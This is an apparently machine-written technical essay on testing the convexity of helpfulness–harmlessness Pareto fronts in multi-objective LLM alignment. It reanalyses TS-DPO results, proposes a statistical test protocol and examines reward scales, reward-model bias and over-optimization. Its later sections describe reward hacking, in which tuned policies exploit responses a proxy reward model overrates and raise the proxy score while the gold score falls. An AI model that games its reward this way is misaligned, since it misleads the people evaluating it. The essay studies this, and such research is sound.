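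The proposed method, TS-DPO, treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their starting values, so the effects of the two updates add together. The main baseline trains the updates with ordinary DPO and adds them directly to the parameters. A reward model scored greedy responses to 100 prompts. Erdogan reports that TS-DPO gave smoother fronts and higher helpfulness at similar verbosity.

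Each method had three sweeps. In one, the coefficients for helpfulness and verbosity summed to one. In the other two, the helpfulness coefficient stayed at 1 while the verbosity coefficient went from 0 to 1 in one sweep and from 0 to 5 in the other. Some coefficient combinations occur in more than one sweep with the same learning rates, so they should describe the same model. The cells below give the reward model's helpfulness and verbosity scores.

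| Method | Coefficients | Sum-to-one sweep | 0-to-1 sweep | 0-to-5 sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-DPO | (1, 0) | 51.83 / 55.11 | 54.50 / 54.03 | 51.83 / 55.11 |
| TS-DPO | (1, 0.5) | – | 54.50 / 59.21 | 54.19 / 58.78 |
| TS-DPO | (1, 1) | – | 51.74 / 55.02 | 56.59 / 59.67 |
| Ordinary DPO | (1, 0) | 31.50 / 23.69 | 50.54 / 49.56 | 51.30 / 49.54 |
| Ordinary DPO | (1, 0.5) | – | 51.72 / 51.31 | 51.14 / 49.43 |
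| Ordinary DPO | (1, 1) | – | 51.11 / 49.14 | 50.87 / 50.07 |

The two results for TS-DPO at (1, 1) differ by 4.9 points in helpfulness and 4.7 in verbosity. Across TS-DPO's sum-to-one sweep, helpfulness varies by 4.8 points and verbosity by 5.2. Two results for the same model therefore differ about as much as the results across that entire front. For ordinary DPO at (1, 0), the results differ by up to 20 points in helpfulness and 26 in verbosity.

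Sampling is an unlikely cause of the mismatches in Erdogan's scores because the responses came from greedy decoding, but rounding can still change greedy responses. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between two 16-bit number formats changed a model's outputs for the same prompt on identical hardware. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With greedy decoding in one of those formats, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 math problems had a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points. Effects of that size could explain the smaller mismatches, but not one of 20 points.

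Retraining doesn't explain the large mismatches well either. Erdogan also measured how often each model gave the preferred response in a test pair a higher probability than the rejected one, which doesn't require generating text. On this measure, the repeated combinations agree to within 0.02. For example, the three helpfulness results for ordinary DPO at (1, 0) are 0.799, 0.799 and 0.798.

A reporting error fits the evidence better. In the results for ordinary DPO, the model with only the verbosity update and the model with both full updates have the same two reward scores, 51.11 and 49.14, although their accuracies on helpfulness are 0.710 and 0.423. The reward scores may be in reverse order in three of the six sweeps: both sweeps of ordinary DPO with coefficients up to 1, and the 0-to-1 sweep of TS-DPO. If they are reversed, the identical scores belong to the same model, (1, 0). The repeated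 combinations then agree to within 0.6 points in helpfulness and 2 in verbosity, except for TS-DPO at (1, 1), where differences of 2.1 and 5.6 points remain. Only the original outputs could confirm this.

Reversing the order would change which coefficients belong to each point in a sweep but not the points themselves, so the plotted shape would stay the same. In TS-DPO's sum-to-one sweep, eight of the nine intermediate models fall below the line between the ends, by up to 2.4 points. But two models from the 0-to-5 sweep, with verbosity coefficients of 1.5 and 2, dominate all eleven models in the sum-to-one sweep, so the apparent dent is not on the best front in the study. For coefficients from 1.5 to 5, the front bulges outward, with a largest chord gap of +4.1.

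A sample of 100 prompts is too small to establish either the apparent dent or the bulge. Assuming scores vary by 10 points from response to response, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the gap in the dent and 3.8 for the gap in the bulge, where the front is much steeper. Shared prompts would reduce both errors, but we would need the scores for individual prompts to calculate by how much.

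### A test protocol

A stronger test of convexity would use the following steps:

1. **Choose the comparisons in advance.** Pick a few well-separated weights and the chords to test them against. Eleven points contain 165 groups of three, and some will show a dent by chance.
2. **Train several seeds at every weight, including the specialists.** Use the final checkpoint throughout, or choose checkpoints on prompts that play no part in the test. Record each policy's KL as well, so that the penalty's effect on the curve isn't mistaken for a dent.
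3. **Score all policies on the same prompts.** Sample several responses per prompt at the temperature that users will get, and keep the individual scores.
4. **Calculate bootstrap intervals for the chord gaps.** A bootstrap repeats the analysis on random redraws of the data. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) redraws the questions, using the same questions for all models, then redraws the responses to each question, and recalculates the front 10,000 times. Its models are fixed, so a test of a training method also has to account for seeds. With only a few seeds, it is safer to calculate one gap per set of runs and use a t-interval. This extends 2.8 standard errors each way with five sets and 4.3 with three, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.
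5. **Correct for the number of gaps.** If nine independent gaps are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by nine, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors. In the earlier example with separate prompts, a gap would then have to be 0.51 from zero with 200 prompts, or 0.16 with 2,000. A bootstrap can also give a simultaneous band, which covers all the gaps together with 95% confidence and is usually less strict because it allows for the points that the gaps share.
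6. **Test the deepest dent again with new prompts and new training runs.** The first estimate of its depth is biased because the researcher picked the deepest one. The second isn't, and as a single planned test it needs no correction.

If the test finds no dent, the lower end of the interval shows how deep a dent could still be. A gap of +0.02 with an interval from −0.30 to +0.34 is compatible with a straight line, a clear bulge or a dent as deep as 0.30, whereas an interval from −0.03 to +0.07 rules out a dent deeper than 0.03 at that point.

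## Reward-model error and the choice of scale

More prompts and training runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a reward model's systematic errors. A reward model that overrates long answers does so on every prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the bias. Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can give the front the wrong shape, because the shape depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order.

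### Bending an axis

Shifting or stretching an axis doesn't change the sign of any chord gap, so centering and rescaling rewards before plotting them is harmless. Other transformations can change whether the front is convex.

On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the midpoint policy scores (0.5, 0.5). Squaring both average scores leaves the endpoints fixed and moves the midpoint to (0.25, 0.25), creating a dent with a chord gap of −0.5. Taking square roots instead moves it to (0.71, 0.71), creating a bulge with a gap of +0.41. Neither transformation changes the order of the policies on either axis, so the same policies stay undominated.

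In general, a transformation that flattens out at high scores, such as the square root, can't turn a bulge into a dent, and one that gets steeper, such as squaring, can't turn a dent into a bulge.

The coin-flip argument applies to averages over responses, so it still holds if we square each response's scores before averaging, but not if we square the averages themselves. With squared scores, a coin flip between specialists that always score (1, 0) and (0, 1) still averages (0.5, 0.5), while a policy that scores (0.5, 0.5) on every response drops to (0.25, 0.25). The best attainable front is therefore convex for both the original and the squared scores, but it can contain different policies in each case.

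### Raw scores, win rates and ratings

Researchers report raw reward scores, win rates against a fixed opponent, and ratings from a judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate is the logistic function of the difference between two raw scores, so it flattens near 0 and 1. The next table shows three policies on each scale, assuming that each policy's raw scores don't vary between responses. The judge rates responses from 1 to 10 and gives a 2, an 8 and a 9 to responses with raw scores of 0, 2 and 4.

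| Scale | First specialist | Middle policy | Second specialist | Chord gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Win rate against an opponent at (0, 0) | (0.98, 0.50) | (0.88, 0.88) | (0.50, 0.98) | +0.28 |
| Win rate against an opponent at (4, 4) | (0.50, 0.02) | (0.12, 0.12) | (0.02, 0.50) | −0.28 |
| Judge rating | (9, 2) | (8, 8) | (2, 9) | +5 |

The front is straight in raw rewards, but in win rates it curves outward against a weak opponent and inward against a strong one. The choice of opponent also affects which policy looks best. Against the weak opponent, the middle policy wins 88% of the time on each quality, while a policy that picks between the specialists by coin flip wins 74%. Against the strong opponent, the middle policy wins 12% of the time and the coin-flip policy wins 26%.

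Scales can differ even within one paper. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents RACO, a method that adjusts training when two objectives conflict. Its fronts for summary quality and conciseness plot the average of a logistic function of the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected summaries. Its fronts for quality and faithfulness plot scores from two judge models. The difference in scale alone could make these fronts differ in shape.

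Human comparisons don't determine which reward scale is right. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that learning a reward up to a monotonic transformation, which preserves the order of scores, is enough for picking the best response. But such a transformation can change whether a front is convex, so judging convexity requires more than the order of scores.

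Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that Bradley–Terry rewards don't automatically measure how much a response is worth to a user. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A user would barely notice the difference between them, but their raw rewards differ by 2.3, the same gap as between responses that win 50% and 91% of the time.

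They replace each raw score with the logarithm of the response's probability of beating a reference answer. This transformation flattens at high scores, so it favors responses that are good on both qualities. For example, a response that wins 90% of the time on both has the same total raw score as one that wins 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. If the two judgments are independent, the balanced response has an 81% chance of winning on both and the other has a 45% chance, and the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of this chance.

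Wang and colleagues tuned a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness and scored it with a larger reward model not used in the tuning. Training on the transformed rewards gave more balanced responses than training on the raw rewards, and more responses that won on both qualities at once. For the baseline, they tried nine linear weightings of the raw rewards but reported only the best, as a single combined win rate plotted against KL. The results therefore show that the scale used in training matters, but they do not show the shape of the front on either scale.

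### Proportional error

Some reward-model errors don't change the front's shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes a proxy reward that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, a response's expected gold reward is its proxy reward moved toward the mean, with its distance from the mean multiplied by the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances.

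With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8. If the two qualities are uncorrelated and averages are measured from zero, proxy points at (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5) become gold points at (4, 0), (2.4, 2.4) and (0, 4), and the chord gap shrinks from +1 to +0.8. If the qualities are correlated, each proxy score also helps predict the other quality. The conversion then mixes the two scores but is still linear, so a straight front stays straight.

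Linear errors are also easier for users to correct. Rame and colleagues prove that if a user's true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy rewards, and merged models cover the whole front, then one of those merged models is optimal for that user, who can reach it by changing only the merging coefficients.

### Biases that reward models share

An error shared by two reward models can hide a conflict between the qualities they are meant to measure. In the earlier Gaussian example, the true rewards have unit variances and a correlation of −0.5, and β is 1. Tuning on the true rewards puts the specialists at (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), relative to the reference policy.

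Suppose that both reward models add the same bonus for length, which has unit variance and is unrelated to either quality. The covariance between the proxy rewards becomes −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The specialists are then at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) in proxy units, so each seems to have improved on both qualities. But they are still at (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) in gold units, so each actually got worse on the quality it wasn't trained for.

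A bias toward length can also create a false conflict between rewards if it is stronger in one reward model than in the other. Suppose every extra 100 tokens lowers true helpfulness and true harmlessness by 1 point each, but the helpfulness model adds a bonus of 2 points and the harmlessness model a bonus of 0.5. Measured helpfulness then rises by 1 point, while measured harmlessness falls by 0.5. A sweep would trace a front from short to long answers, even though the shortest answers are best on both qualities.

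Length bias changes the shape of the front if compromise policies write longer or shorter answers than specialists. Suppose that the gold scores are (4, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 4), so the middle policy is 1 point below the line between the other two. If it writes longer answers, perhaps because it adds warnings as well as answering the question, and earns an extra point for length from each reward model, it appears at (2.5, 2.5), 1 point above the line.

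Such biases are common. Lambert gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models tuned on raw helpfulness scores formatted more of their answers as lists, and models tuned on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a professional such as a therapist or lawyer.

A reward model can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The helpfulness model did better on standard tests of helpfulness, but the harmlessness model did better on adversarial ones, which penalize answers that seem helpful but are imprecise. An axis labeled "helpfulness" may therefore partly measure how helpful an answer looks.

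Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but not a bias they all share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap in gold reward between a policy tuned on the average of n reward models and one tuned on the gold reward itself shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the reward models' errors average out to zero, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

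A second judge has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues caution that results obtained with an artificial gold reward model may not hold for people, partly because reward models tend to be correlated with one another. Human ratings have biases too. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites evidence that superficial features such as complexity and assertiveness sway human preferences.

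### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when further tuning raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. They optimized against each proxy with reinforcement learning or by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n).

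With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at its peak, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and the fit correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

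"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced the damage from over-optimization, but a larger policy made little difference. In that setup, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the training early. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Comparing policies at equal KL therefore removes the penalty's effect on the shape of a front, but it doesn't ensure that two different methods have exploited the reward model equally.

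Aouad and colleagues later measured how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The peak rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. A reward with less preference data should also peak at a lower KL, so one end of a front may start to fall before the other.

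Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect outside language models, in small simulated environments such as grids that an agent has to cross. The gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 tests, so over-optimization was common but not inevitable. They explain over-optimization by the geometry of the attainable set, which has flat sides and corners. Training on a slightly wrong proxy can lead to the same corner as training on the gold reward, but once the proxy is wrong enough, the policy jumps to a different corner.

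For language models with a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gold reward lost by tuning on a proxy. The loss depends on e raised to the proxy's error divided by β. If a reward model overrates a response by 1 point, a specialist trained on that reward multiplies the response's odds by an extra factor of e^(1/β). The factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and 28 when β is 0.3. A balanced policy gives the same reward half the weight, which reduces these factors to 1.6 and 5.3. Over-optimization should therefore harm specialists most, as long as the two reward models overrate different responses.

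### A proxy front redrawn in gold units

The scores in the following example are invented, but the calculation is exact for a policy that reaches the optimum of the penalized objective.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy rewards | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.30 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Harmless | 0.30 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Worthless | 0.38 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
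| Overrated for helpfulness | 0.01 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Overrated for harmlessness | 0.01 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

Both reward models score 98% of the reference policy's responses correctly. The tuned policies again come from exponential tilting, now with the weighted proxy rewards. Averaging the proxy rewards under each policy gives the proxy front, and averaging the gold rewards gives the gold front. The next table omits the second specialist because it mirrors the first.

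| β | First specialist, proxy | Balanced policy, proxy | Chord gap, proxy | First specialist, gold | Balanced policy, gold | Chord gap, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.62, 0.20) | (0.84, 0.84) | −0.14 | (1.43, 0.19) | (0.78, 0.78) | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | (2.13, 0.03) | (0.97, 0.97) | −0.22 | (1.55, 0.03) | (0.85, 0.85) | +0.12 |
| 0.3 | (2.48, 0.00) | (1.05, 1.05) | −0.37 | (1.03, 0.00) | (0.83, 0.83) | +0.63 |

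As β falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the specialist's helpfulness rises from 2.13 to 2.48 in proxy units but falls from 1.55 to 1.03 in gold units. At β = 0.3, it gives the overrated response 48% of the time. The balanced policy gives an overrated response only 15% of the time and loses 0.02 of gold reward on each quality.

The KL penalty causes a dent in the proxy front at every β, as in the earlier example with three responses. In gold units, the dent becomes a bulge because the ends have moved inward. The best attainable gold front is the straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and at β = 0.3 all three tuned policies are well below it. A positive chord gap in gold units can therefore result from over-optimized specialists rather than an especially good compromise.

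The effect reverses if both reward models overrate the same response. In this case, a single response with a probability of 0.02, proxy rewards of (2.5, 2.5) and no gold reward replaces the two overrated ones. At β = 0.5, the balanced policy gives this response 38% of the time and each specialist gives it 15% of the time. The proxy front bulges by 0.64, while the gold front has a dent 0.53 deep. The direction in which reward-model error bends a front therefore depends on whether the models make the same errors.

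Stopping each specialist before its gold reward falls could protect the ends of the front. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method of this kind. It finds the proxy score at which the reward model stops tracking a gold model, then trains policies to hold that score. Applying it to a front would require a gold judge for each reward.

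### The same policies under two judges

To test whether a front keeps its shape when the judge changes, researchers would have to score every policy in a sweep with both judges and compare the chord gaps. Several of the studies discussed here come close, but none reports this test, and none of the recent ones has people rate the policies in a sweep over weights.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, by Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), has the most suitable setup. Their method trains a model to produce varied responses, so that picking the best of several for a given quality works well. They tuned Alpaca-7B with several weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, using 4-billion-parameter reward models. They then scored the policies on 1,000 prompts with 32-billion-parameter gold reward models, because human ratings can be costly.

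The new method didn't beat ordinary tuning on a weighted sum when users got a single response, but its front was further out when they got the best of four. These results show how the methods rank in gold units, but not whether the front's shape changed, because Takakura and colleagues report no matching front in proxy units.

They also adjusted β to aim for a KL of 0.1 nats in every run. This rules out dents caused by unequal KL, but it leaves little room for over-optimization. For comparison, picking the better of two random responses gives a KL of about 0.19 nats by the standard formula. Even a perfect match between the proxy and gold fronts at this distance would be weak evidence about specialists that have moved much further from the reference policy.

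In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, two judge models scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of policies trained at five weights, and GPT-5.1 then compared RACO's responses with those of other methods at three of the weights. GPT-5.1 gave one overall verdict that put harmlessness first, so its results can't be plotted as a front or used to test convexity. RACO lost to some of the other methods where harmlessness had the most weight. This fits the fronts, where RACO was slightly less harmless but much more helpful at those weights. The two kinds of judge broadly agreed on the ranking of methods.

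*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports that GPT-4's evaluations align closely with reward model scores. This agreement supports the paper's ranking of methods, but the scores could still be a nonlinear function of the quality they measure, which can change the apparent shape of the front. In the table of win rates, for example, the policies have the same order on each quality whichever scale is used, but the chord gap changes sign between scales.

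*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares methods using preference models, GPT-4o and Perspective API, a toxicity detector, but does not redraw a front with their scores. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) scores its fronts with the reward and cost models used in training, so the fronts are entirely in proxy units. The judge scores for Pareto-Lenient Consensus are averages for single policies. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with MODPO, the training labels changed along with the judges, so the two sets of fronts describe different policies.

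The missing test would take little work for anyone who has saved the responses from a sweep, since a second judge only has to score them again. The formulas of Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest an even easier version that needs no training. Researchers would sample responses from the reference policy, score each one for both qualities with the proxy and gold models, and reweight the samples as in the example above. The same samples would give both fronts and an estimate of each policy's KL.

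Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimates for a single reward usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but needed more when the penalty was weak. The reweighted fronts would describe exact optima, while the policies they trained with PPO and GRPO earned much less reward at the same KL. Reweighting also can't reveal a reward-model error that never appears in the samples. If the reference policy gives an overrated response once in a million attempts, 1,000 samples will almost certainly not include it, but a policy trained for long against the reward model may still learn to produce it.
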